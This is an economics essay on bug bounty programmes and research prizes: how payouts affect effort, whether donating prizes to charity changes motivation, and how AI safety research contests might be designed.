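ARC's rule of paying for every proposal that cleared a bar has a long history in computer security. A bounty is a payment promised to anyone who delivers a specified result, and software companies offer bounties to outsiders who find security flaws in their products. Google has done so since 2010, and in 2025 it paid more than $17 million to over 700 people, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. With that much activity, researchers can estimate how many more flaws people find when the reward rises, which they can't do with the handful of AI safety prizes.

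### When a bounty turns into a contest

A bounty programme usually has no fixed number of winners. If one person finds a flaw in Gmail and another finds one in YouTube, Google pays both, so each earns something like a piece rate, with a lot of luck involved. Google's rules in early 2025 stated that the programme was not a competition, but they paid only the first person to report a given flaw. Two people who found the same flaw were therefore competing for a single prize, even if they didn't know it.

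Suppose a flaw carries a $10,000 bounty, and each of the four researchers from the earlier example has a 50% chance of finding it in a month. If several find it, each is equally likely to have been first.

| Researchers looking for the same flaw | Chance that somebody finds it | Expected reward each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5,000 |
| 2 | 75% | $3,750 |
| 3 | 88% | $2,917 |
| 4 | 94% | $2,344 |

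If a month's work costs each researcher $3,000, two of the four will search and the other two will stay away. If all four looked for different flaws, each could expect $5,000 in bounties, and the company would on average pay $20,000 for two flaws.

Duplicates also weaken the incentive for those who do search. A researcher with three rivals gets paid for only 47% of the flaws she finds, so a find is worth about $4,700 to her instead of $10,000. But she also has a reason to hurry. In the extreme case, somebody is certain to find the flaw eventually, and each researcher's chance of being first is proportional to her effort. The bounty is then the lottery contest from the first section, and each of the four puts in $1,875 worth of effort.

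A race to report first can encourage people to submit incomplete reports. Apple discourages this by paying for the first complete and actionable report, even if someone else sent a less complete one earlier.

Bounties also leave the searcher with all the risk of finding nothing. Google offers some experienced researchers grants that they keep even if they find no flaw. In 2021 more than 120 people received a total of over $200,000 in these grants, according to Google (2022), compared with $8.7 million in ordinary rewards.

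### What higher rewards have bought

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) made what they describe as the first academic estimate of how bug hunters respond to money. They used private data from HackerOne, Ng's employer, which runs bounty programmes for other companies. The data cover more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. They related the number of valid reports each programme received per month to the average bounty, the programme's age, the company's revenue and several other characteristics.

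Doubling the bounty was associated with about half an extra valid report a month, compared with the median programme's four. The elasticity is between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10% higher bounty brings 1% to 2% more reports. Sridhar and Ng conclude that bug hunters are largely motivated by things other than money, such as experience, reputation or altruism.

The low elasticity doesn't establish that bug hunters care little about money. Like the people who prepared fundraising envelopes, they may badly want the money and still be unable to do much more. Sridhar and Ng also think their estimate is probably too low, because they could not measure how serious the flaws were. A month whose only report is of a serious flaw has a high average bounty, which makes high bounties look ineffective at drawing more reports.

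Companies that pay larger bounties may also differ in other ways. Sridhar and Ng used instrumental variables, a method for separating cause from correlation, for the number of new programmes and the time companies took to fix flaws, but not for the bounty. When they used dollar amounts instead of their logarithms and compared each programme only with itself over time, the bounty's effect was no longer statistically significant.

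A change at Google provides better evidence, because the rewards rose on a known date. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 and kept rewards for its least sensitive services the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, by Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, compares reports from before the change with those from the six months after it. The data include 957 distinct bugs from 487 people. The study stops at the end of 2024 because AI tools and higher rewards at other companies made the 2025 data harder to interpret.

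| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Most sensitive services | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

*The monthly counts in the last row are approximate and follow from other figures in the study.*

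The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but it may overstate the effect. Bugs also rose by 11% in two Google programmes whose published rates stayed the same, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant jump in the total at the time of the change. The total didn't rise when they excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme and publicity that October.

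The increase in bugs in the most sensitive services is more convincing. It coincided with the change in rewards, did not occur in the comparison programmes, and remained when the researchers left out the cloud bugs. But the elasticity of 7 is estimated from only about 25 bugs, so its exact size is unreliable. The figure for exceptionally good reports may be biased, because Google's reviewers decided which reports qualified and presumably knew about the new rates.

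Each additional bug cost Google roughly $11,500, nearly eight times the old average payment. The average payment rose from $1,507 to $4,175, so Google paid about $148,000 more a month for 13 more bugs. The cost per additional bug was high partly because the higher rates also applied to flaws that people would have reported anyway. Google did get better bugs for the money, though, and a single serious flaw could cost it far more than $11,500.

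### Who responded to the money

The number of people reporting to Google for the first time each month stayed about the same after the increase, but a small group of these newcomers were unusually productive. People already in the programme also found more high-value bugs. The share of bugs in Google's ordinary services, a less valuable category, fell by half.

Wang and colleagues explain this with two types of bug hunter. Professionals earn a living from finding flaws and go where the pay is best. Others come across a flaw while using a product, and need enough money to make writing it up worthwhile but care little about earning more. Programme managers at HackerOne similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners want exposure and care little about the pay, while the best hunters have other options and respond to it.

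Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, which Wang and colleagues could not observe. Google doesn't need to care where they came from, but a funder who wants more safety research in total would gain little by drawing researchers away from other safety work.

Offering money at all seems to have had a larger effect on entry than raising the amount. Google (2012) reported that the vast majority of the first people to report bugs for pay had never sent it one before, though publicity around the launch may have attracted some of them. Widening the range of flaws that qualify may also bring people in. Microsoft recently did so, and the number of people it paid rose from 344 to 562 in a year, while total payouts rose only from $17 million to just over $20 million, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.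 Hunters also had better AI tools by then, which may explain part of the increase.

### Income, jobs and recognition

In surveys, money plays a larger role than Sridhar and Ng's conclusion suggests. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Akgul and others in which rewards were among the most important motives. Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* describes an older HackerOne report on nearly 1,700 hunters. About 14% of them earned at least 90% of their income from bounties, and another 25% earned at least half. Only about 3% made at least $100,000 a year. Most hunters worked part-time, and Sridhar and Ng report that 27% were full-time students.

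People can depend on bounties for income and also want to learn or become known, and the programmes cater to both. Google keeps a public leaderboard, and said in 2022 that it knew many hunters were using their results to find jobs. Meta's *Hacker Plus* scheme places hunters in leagues by their results and gives the higher leagues badges, invitations and bonuses on top of the usual bounties. Microsoft awards recognition points separately from money, so a report that doesn't qualify for a bounty can still earn points.

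There is less evidence that recognition changes how much people do. Sridhar and Ng mention HackerOne's finding that far more hunters take part in a company's programme once the company starts publishing the flaws they find. This fits the career model, but companies may open up in other ways at the same time, which could also attract hunters.

A company's fame seems to matter very little. A company at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers received only 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. Finding a flaw at a well-known company should be more impressive, but such companies may have fewer flaws that are easy to find, which would hide some of fame's effect on effort.

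### Giving the reward to charity

Bug bounties are the closest equivalent to a donated prize outside the laboratory. Google offered to match any reward a hunter gave to charity when it launched its programme, and the offer was still in its rules in early 2025. Meta promises in its *Payout guidelines* to match all donated bounties, and Apple doubles rewards that go to qualifying causes. Microsoft (2019) announced that HackerOne, which had started processing the company's bounty payments, could also send awards to charities.

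In theory, a donated bounty should motivate people better than a fixed prize that goes to the same charity whoever wins. With a bounty, the charity gets nothing if nobody finds the flaw, and probably nothing if a rival finds it, since most hunters keep the cash. Even a pure altruist therefore has a reason to search.

Google has published how much money went to charity in each of several years. The figures for 2019 to 2022 come from its annual reviews (Google (2020) and Google's *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2021) through Google's *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2023)). 9to5Google reported the 2018 figures, and the first row comes from Google's 2012 post.

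| Period | Rewards | Given to charity | Charity as a share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to early 2012 (web flaws) | $410,000 | $19,000 | 5% |
| 2018 | $3.4 million | $181,000 | 5% |
| 2019 | $6.5 million | $500,000 | 8% |
| 2020 | $6.7 million | $280,000 | 4% |
| 2021 | $8.7 million | $300,000 | 3% |
| 2022 | $12 million | $230,000 | 2% |

Hunters may have given less than this. The totals for some years may include Google's own matching money. Google also donates rewards that nobody claims within 12 months, and SecurityWeek reported that Google donated the rewards for flaws found by its own scanning software. The 2019 total is especially puzzling, because Google called it five times the amount in any earlier year, but it was less than three times the 2018 figure.

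The share is low even compared with the Southampton students, who gave away about 19% of their last session's pay on the same matching terms. But the students were dividing much smaller sums than a bug hunter, who may be giving up a month's rent. The option to donate is also easy to overlook. Meta puts it in a "More options" menu, and Apple asks hunters to reply to the email about their reward.

Bounty hunters who donate their rewards get little public credit for it. The rules at Google, Meta and Apple provide for recognising people who find flaws, but not those who donate the reward. Donors can tell people themselves, but that may look like boasting.

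A rough calculation suggests that the option to donate adds little effort. With matching, a $10,000 reward becomes a $20,000 donation, so someone who doesn't care about warm glow or image donates only if she values a dollar for the charity at more than 50 cents. If she values it at 70 cents, the donation is worth $14,000 to her, 40% more than the cash. At an elasticity of 0.2, she would find 8% more flaws. If such people account for 5% of the flaws found, the total rises by 0.4%, or about one bug every five months at the rate Google received them in late 2024. This leaves out people who join only because of the option, but their rewards would also count in the donated share, which is small.

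These donations are voluntary, and hunters choose them after they have done the work. Meta requires donation in one scheme. *Expanding Our Bug Bounty Program to Address Scraping* (2021) announced rewards for people who found scraped datasets, which are collections of users' information copied from the site with automated tools. Meta pays these rewards only to charities that the finders choose, because it didn't want to give anyone a reason to scrape data and then report it. The minimum reward is $500, and Meta matches the donation.

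Flaws that make scraping possible have the same minimum reward, but the finder can keep the cash. Comparing the number of flaws and datasets reported would be the closest field test of a compulsory donation so far, although finding each takes different skills. The totals in Google's reviews can't replace this test, because the reviews for 2019, 2021 and 2022 don't give the number of donors, and a later donation doesn't show whether the person would have worked less without the option.

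### Bounties for failures in AI systems

AI developers have begun to offer bounties for flaws in their own systems. Wang and colleagues link the growing interest in bounties for AI safety to new programmes at Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google first accepted reports about generative AI under its programme for product abuse, then started a separate one for AI in 2025. The AI programme pays up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, but it doesn't cover problems with content, such as hallucinations (information a model makes up).

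Meta also accepts reports about generative AI. In 2024 it received nearly 10,000 reports of all kinds and paid more than $2.3 million, according to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). As of August 2026, its payout guidelines offer up to $5,000 for reports of "prompt smuggling", a way of manipulating an AI system through its input, and up to $130,000 for reports of flaws that give access to users' private content.

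The largest rewards thus go to flaws that expose data or give an attacker control, which companies already know how to check and price. Apple can verify some claims automatically because it plants markers called Target Flags in its software. A hunter who captures one has proved that the attack works and gets paid before Apple has fixed the flaw. Such a test is harder to design for an AI system that gives bad advice or pursues the wrong goal. If reviewers have to judge these failures, luck in their decisions will weaken the incentive to work, as it does in research prizes.

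Some hunters work at invitation-only events. Google's first event devoted to AI, in Tokyo in April 2025, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 a report. An event on its cloud products two months later paid about $12,300 a report, and one in Las Vegas that August paid about $4,900. Rewards for AI flaws were therefore neither especially high nor especially low. Google doesn't say how many people took part, so the reward per person is unknown.

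Private programmes, which hunters can join only by invitation, keep out many bad reports. On HackerOne, public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones, but about ten times as many invalid reports. In Sridhar and Ng's data, being public was associated with only about one more valid report a month. But newcomers can't use private programmes to build a reputation, because they need one to get in.

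### Secrecy and credit

Bounty programmes restrict what hunters can say about their work. Apple pays nothing to anyone who discloses a flaw before the fix is out, even if they have already captured a Target Flag. Google usually doesn't pay people who publish a flaw without giving it reasonable notice or who first sell the information to a broker. These rules protect users, but they also delay when hunters can show others what they did.

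People who find flaws in ordinary software usually get public credit after a short delay. Apple resolves most reports within 90 days and then names the finder in a public security notice, unless the finder prefers to remain anonymous. A few months' wait should hardly reduce the value of the credit to someone building a career. Google has also made it easier for hunters to publish their reports afterwards.

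AI failures could differ from security flaws because the finder may never be able to publish, and would then lose much of the career benefit. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that the company's usual disclosure practices also apply to generative AI, but that the industry had not yet had a chance to develop norms for flaws in these systems. The usual practice relies on a fix, after which publication does little harm. A developer may be unable to remove a weakness from a model as completely as it can repair a line of code, and the details might help someone attack another company's model.

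If a bounty programme requires lasting secrecy, the developer could still announce the researcher's name and how serious the flaw was. That would preserve some of the credit, but other researchers would have to take the developer's word for how good the work was. The programme would therefore have to pay more cash to get the same effort.

### When AI writes the reports

All the evidence on elasticities comes from a time when people did most of the searching. AI tools have since made it easy to produce reports that look serious but are wrong. Apple now suspends people for 180 days if they repeatedly submit ineligible reports, including AI findings that no person has checked, and may ban those suspended more than twice. The Internet Bug Bounty, another programme, has paused submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*.

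Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, reports that Google has raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut what it pays for flaws in its Chrome browser. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) interprets such changes as a shift from paying for possible flaws, which AI finds easily, to paying for confirmed flaws reported with the information needed to fix them. Under such a scheme, the number of reports is an even worse measure of how hard people worked.

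AI tools may also make bounties more like contests. If hunters use similar tools on the same software, they will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose that a new tool raises each of the four researchers' chances of finding the $10,000 flaw from 50% to 90%. The expected reward for someone searching alone would rise from $5,000 to $9,000. With all four searching, each researcher's expected reward would rise only from $2,344 to $2,500, because several of them will usually find the flaw and only the first is paid. If the tool also reduces the time or money needed to search, more people will join in and each person's expected reward will fall.

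## Would donated prizes or public credit draw effort from safety researchers?

Nobody has offered AI safety researchers a donated prize and measured how hard they worked for it. The nearest evidence comes from students and online workers who did short tasks for charity, and from bug hunters, who rarely donate their rewards. How far this evidence applies to safety researchers depends on how a research contest differs from those settings.

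### How a research contest differs from the experiments

The table gives a judgement on each of seven differences. "Weaker" means that the experiments probably overstate how well a donated prize would do in a research contest, compared with a prize of the same size that the winner keeps.

| | Most experiments | Research contest | Donated prize | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of work | Minutes or hours | Weeks or more | Weaker | Low |
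| What counts | Quantity | Quality, as judges see it | Unclear | Very low |
| Size of stakes | Cents to a few dollars | Thousands of dollars | Weaker | Fairly high |
| Who takes part | Students, online workers | Trained researchers | Slightly stronger | Low |
| Attachment to the cause | Usually slight | Often strong | Slightly stronger | Low |
| Who sees the result | Usually nobody | Colleagues and employers | Stronger for newcomers | Moderate |
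| Freedom to stay out | Little | Complete | Weaker | High |

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 prizes for solving a problem the sponsor set in advance, and the 12 paid in full took a median of three years. Contests in AI safety have been shorter, but a winning entry can still take weeks. The warm glow that keeps a student typing for another half-hour may not keep a researcher going for a month. It might if people enjoy every hour they spend on the cause, but the Southampton experiment, one of the longest tests of a charity payment, covered only four hours of work. Longer work also leaves more room to cut back. Someone pressing keys for ten minutes can only slow down a little, while a researcher can spend 20 hours on a paper instead of 200, so any fall in the effective prize should reduce effort more in research than in a short task.

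The experimenters mostly measured how much people produced, but judges rank papers by quality. A donated prize could make people think harder about whether their paper is useful, or it could just lead them to write more pages. Experiments on copying references and stuffing envelopes provide almost no evidence about which is more likely.

People stopped working harder for charity than for their own pay once a few dollars were at stake. Nobody has tested stakes of thousands of dollars, but there is no sign that the pattern reverses.

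Researchers may care less about money than online workers do, since many accept lower pay in exchange for things they value. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologists and found that firms that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much pay they would need in jobs with and without publishing. The answers varied widely. More able scientists wanted more money to give up publishing, while some respondents seemed to see publishing as a burden. Public credit may therefore appeal most to the able researchers a sponsor wants, although this survey asked about hypothetical jobs.

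Part of the pay that scientists appear to give up reflects who becomes a scientist. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) estimated the pay gap between universities and industry at 28%, but only 13% after adjusting for self-selection and personal characteristics. Scientists who take less pay also get something for themselves in return, such as a publication record or more interesting work, so their choice doesn't show that they would work as hard for money that goes to a charity.

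The Southampton students who had recently volunteered responded most to a donation. Safety researchers are often strongly attached to their cause too, but a donation may motivate them less. The students were doing a dull job, and the donation gave it a purpose, while researchers already serve their cause by writing a paper on AI safety, wherever the prize money goes.

Winning a research prize still helps a scientist's career when the sponsor donates the money, because colleagues and possible employers see who won. A donated prize should therefore motivate people more than it would in an anonymous experiment, at least those whose reputations are still forming. The prize may not have to be famous. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) found that, across more than 2,000 science prizes, a prize's prestige did not predict cumulative advantage, the tendency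 of recognised scientists to pull further ahead of their peers. But a new prize that nobody in the field has heard of could still do very little for a winner's career.

Whether donated prizes or public credit would draw effort depends most on whether people are free to stay out. In the experiment by Schwartz and colleagues on Prolific, workers who had just finished one paid job could either leave or take a second job finding 25 links to pictures of animals.

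| Pay for the second job | Accepted | Links per person who accepted | Links per person invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 to keep | 60.5% | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| £1 to keep or donate | 47.6% | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| £1 to charity | 21.1% | 17.2 | 3.6 |
| 1p to keep | 23.6% | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| 1p to keep or donate | 19.0% | 15.5 | 2.9 |
| 1p to charity | 12.6% | 17.8 | 2.2 |

*The last column is the product of the two before it.*

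When the payment was £1, people who accepted the task worked about equally hard whether the money went to them or to charity. But so many refused to work for the charity that the experimenters got only a third as many links from the people they invited as when workers kept the money. Experiments that recruit people before telling them who will get the money can't detect this. Schwartz and colleagues found the same reluctance in all four experiments in the version of the study published in 2021. However, £1 is much less than a research prize, and these workers had no colleagues to impress.

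### A donated $20,000

Suppose four junior researchers compete for $20,000, and winning improves a junior researcher's reputation by an amount worth $15,000 to her. If the winner keeps the money, the effective prize, P, is $35,000. If the sponsor instead gives the money to one charity whoever wins, the donation doesn't count toward P because it doesn't depend on her winning. Winning still gives her a warm glow worth $1,000 and the same reputation gain, so P is $16,000. Effort in the lottery contest is proportional to P, so it falls by 54%.

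Now suppose the four are senior researchers, who gain only $2,000 in reputation by winning.

| | P if the winner keeps $20,000 | P if one charity gets it | Fall in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four junior researchers | $35,000 | $16,000 | 54% |
| Four senior researchers | $22,000 | $3,000 | 86% |

All of these inputs are invented. Stern's estimate makes a reputational gain of thousands of dollars believable, but nobody has measured that gain for a safety prize, or a researcher's warm glow. Other values would change the percentages a good deal. If each researcher competed for a different charity, and valued a dollar for her own at 30 cents and a dollar for a rival's at 10 cents, the donation would add $4,000 to P, and the falls would be 43% and 68%.

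Donating the prize also reduces entry. With the $300 outside option from the earlier examples, ten junior researchers would compete for a prize they keep and seven for a donated one. Among senior researchers, the number would drop from eight to three, and probably further, since their time is worth more.

The effects compound when junior and senior researchers compete with each other. If the two are equally able, the senior researcher wins 39% of the time when the winner keeps the prize and 16% when it is donated. Because she has nearly given up, the junior researcher needs to do less to beat her, and the junior's effort falls by 74% instead of 54%. A donated prize could therefore turn a contest for the whole field into a less intense one for newcomers.

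### When donating the money raises effort

Let M be the prize and G the extra warm glow and better image that a contestant gets from winning a donated prize instead of a prize she keeps. If everyone plays for one charity, donating the money changes P by G − M. It raises effort only if

G > M,

so the gain in warm glow and image has to be worth more to her than the money she gives up. With different charities, the condition is G > (1 − a + b)M, where a and b are the values she puts on a dollar for her own charity and for a rival's. With the values above, G must exceed 80% of the prize.

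The warm glow and image from donating a $50 prize could plausibly be worth more than the $50. Plenty of researchers would pay $50 to be known for giving their winnings away, and some would find it slightly embarrassing to accept $50 for a paper. For a $50,000 prize, the warm glow and image would have to be worth more than many people earn in half a year. The charity experiments suggest that warm glow barely grows with the donation, so the combined value of warm glow and image would stay roughly the same while the prize grew a thousandfold. If that value, G, were $1,000, as in the example, donating would raise effort only for prizes below $1,000.

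Image might grow more than warm glow does, because giving up $50,000 is impressive. But a winner who had to donate the prize hasn't given anything up. And a contestant who would prefer the charity to have the $50,000 can compete for a cash prize of her own and then donate it. This gives her more reason to work, because the charity gets her money only if she wins. A compulsory donation can motivate her more than a cash prize only if competing for cash is itself a drawback for her, or if she can't accept the cash at all.

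Three things could overturn the conclusion for large prizes.

- Contestants may be rich. P measures everything in the money a contestant would give up for it, and someone with plenty of money might give up $50,000 for a satisfaction that a student would value at $1,000. Rethink Priorities notes that people with established careers in computer science probably earn a good amount already.
- Colleagues may disapprove of taking money for safety work. The disapproval would have to be severe, though. In the example, keeping the $20,000 would have to cost the junior researcher $19,000 in reputation before the two prizes motivated her equally. Since winning gains her only $15,000 in reputation, she would have to look worse after winning and keeping the money than after losing.
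- Employers may forbid outside pay. The own prize is then worth only its credit, $15,000 to the junior researcher, and the donated prize is worth $16,000. This is the clearest case for donating, and a sponsor could check it by asking the employers.

### Four ways to run the contest

A sponsor could let the winner keep the prize, donate it, let the winner choose, or offer no money and publish everyone's scores. The table uses the example's invented values. The last row also uses the career model, in which publishing the scores of four equal contestants produces about 2.9 times as much effort as naming only the winner.

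| Design | P, junior / senior | Entry | Likely entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prize | $35,000 / $22,000 | Highest | The widest mix, including outsiders and people who come for the money |
| Donated prize | $16,000 / $3,000 | Low | Newcomers seeking credit, people who can't take outside pay |
| Winner's choice | Up to $35,000 / $22,000 | In between | Much like the own prize, minus those who dislike the choice |
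| Credit and published scores | About $43,000 / $5,700 | Uncertain | People who think others underrate them |

A prize that winners keep should draw plenty of effort from both groups, and cash appeals even to people whose colleagues have never heard of the contest. These outsiders can be valuable. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review by Rethink Priorities, describes a study by Jeppesen and Lakhani of 166 scientific challenges on an online platform, in which people from distant fields were more likely to solve the problem. It also describes an analysis by Boudreau and others of 10,000 software contests, in which limiting the number of contestants made each work harder but reduced the chance of an exceptionally good solution. Larger contests did better when the problem was very uncertain. A sponsor who wants one good idea should therefore care more about attracting entrants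 than about how hard each one works.

The main argument against cash is that it may attract the wrong people and reward the wrong work. In *How Do Nascent Social Entrepreneurs Respond to Rewards?*, Ganguli, Huysentruyt and Le Coq (2020) tested this with a British agency that supports new social enterprises. The agency emailed 431 people who had expressed interest in a grant. It randomly varied whether the email stressed the chance to do good, the £5,000 in cash or the mentoring, which was worth about the same. All winners received the same package.

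Of those whose email stressed doing good, 71% submitted a full application. The cash email reduced that share by 14.5 percentage points. The people it attracted had used more words about money in their earlier forms, and their projects were 22 percentage points less likely to serve disadvantaged groups. But their applications were more likely to win. Fewer were incomplete, and they included more about the applicant's past recognition. A year later, winners who had received the cash email were working nearly eight hours a week less on their ventures than those who had received the other email, and had helped fewer people find jobs.

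This is the best evidence that emphasising money can bring in people who are good at impressing judges and less good at the work, but it isn't strong. Only 64 of the 95 winners answered the final survey, and most of the other word counts that might have revealed a social motive showed no significant difference. The experiment varied what the email emphasised, not the reward, so it supports putting a prize's purpose in the headline but not removing the cash.

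The best argument for a donated prize is that the charity gets the money. In the example, donating the $20,000 reduces the four researchers' work by $14,250, but the charity gets $20,000. A sponsor who thinks a dollar does as much good at the charity as a dollar's worth of extra research should prefer to donate. However, nearly all the remaining effort comes from credit. The sponsor could give the charity $20,000 separately, run the contest for credit alone, and lose only the effort from $1,000 of warm glow.

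A donated prize is also likely to take effort from other safety work. Public credit and the warm glow of giving appeal mostly to people already in the field, so even if total effort looks respectable, much of it may be hours that safety researchers would have spent on other safety problems. Prizes that winners keep have the same weakness, but they also give outsiders a reason to enter.

Letting winners choose whether to keep or donate a prize can discourage people from entering, although in the standard model the choice is at least as good as a prize they keep. On Prolific, offering the choice lowered entry by 13 percentage points at £1, and only 7% of those who took the job donated the pound. Schwartz and colleagues also tried letting workers give away 10% or 14% of their pay, and fixing a small charitable share in advance, and fewer people took part each time. It may be better not to mention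 donating until the contest is over. The winner can then still give the money away, and nobody stays out to avoid being asked.

In the table, credit with published scores ranks highest for junior researchers, above $20,000 in cash. That figure is the least reliable in this comparison. Besides relying on the career model's assumptions, it assumes that the scores measure ability reasonably well and that future employers read them. Published scores may also deter established researchers, and they give entrants a strong incentive to write what the judges like.

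There is some historical evidence that credit can work without much cash. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied prizes for agricultural technology in England between 1839 and 1939. In one of their estimates, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents. But medals could also help firms sell their products, since a plough maker could advertise its medal to farmers. Rethink Priorities reviewed six studies of money and prestige and concluded that prestige is the stronger incentive, although the studies disagree. Prestige also costs money. Jim English, an expert McKinsey interviewed, said that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 a year or more to run, including publicity and administration.

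A sponsor could also combine cash with published scores. In the example, that would add $20,000 to the last row for both groups and bring back some of the senior researchers whom credit alone doesn't motivate.

### Prizes or grants

All four designs pay nothing until the work is done. In *Push or Pull?*, Rietzke (2015) describes grants as a push, because they subsidise what goes into research, and prizes as a pull, because they reward what comes out. A prize gives researchers a stronger reason to produce results but leaves them with the whole risk of failure.

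That risk falls unevenly. Proto magazine (2014) points out that prizes may favour academics who already have a steady income. It quotes a researcher who heard from a small business's team that they wouldn't enter another contest without a substantial prize, because the first had taken so much time from the business. Donating the prize makes this worse. A student without funding might risk a month's unpaid work for a chance at $20,000, but a donated prize wouldn't help with her living expenses.

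*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* says that economic theory has no general answer about when prizes work better than grants. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a prize when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not, or when there is no market for the result. AI safety meets the second condition better than the first. Nobody knows how to solve its problems, but researchers also disagree about what a solution to many of them would look like. A report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, says that grants support most long-term, fundamental research.

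The same review estimates that entrants in large prizes together spend 2 to 10 times the prize money. If safety researchers did the same, prizes would be a bargain for sponsors. But the estimate rests on figures that its authors had not checked, mostly from famous prizes such as the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, where companies and wealthy backers paid for publicity. The estimate doesn't cover prizes that the winner has to give away.

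Rethink Priorities suggests that very large salaries for alignment researchers might achieve more than a very large prize, because a salary pays for nearly full-time work while a prize may draw ten hours of optional attention. But a funder has to know whom to hire, and people also compete for grants. Of the 431 people in the British experiment, 290 wrote full applications and 95 got the money. The other 195 applicants had produced only proposals, whereas people who lose a research contest have at least done some research.

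Entrants can benefit from a contest even if they lose. Rethink Priorities' review describes a study by Sigurdson of the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a US government contest for driverless vehicles. Over the following ten years, participants had 31% more co-authors a year than comparable researchers who did not take part. For a field as small as AI safety, new collaborations might be worth as much as the entries.

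Schwartz and colleagues propose paying people to take part and then using charity to motivate them. Nobody seems to have tried this with researchers. A sponsor could pay ten shortlisted researchers $2,000 each to write a full paper, then donate the main prize in the winner's name. The $2,000 doesn't depend on winning, so it leaves P unchanged and doesn't make anyone work harder. But it compensates researchers for part of the time spent on a losing entry, which matters because the donated prize did most of its damage by leading people to stay out.
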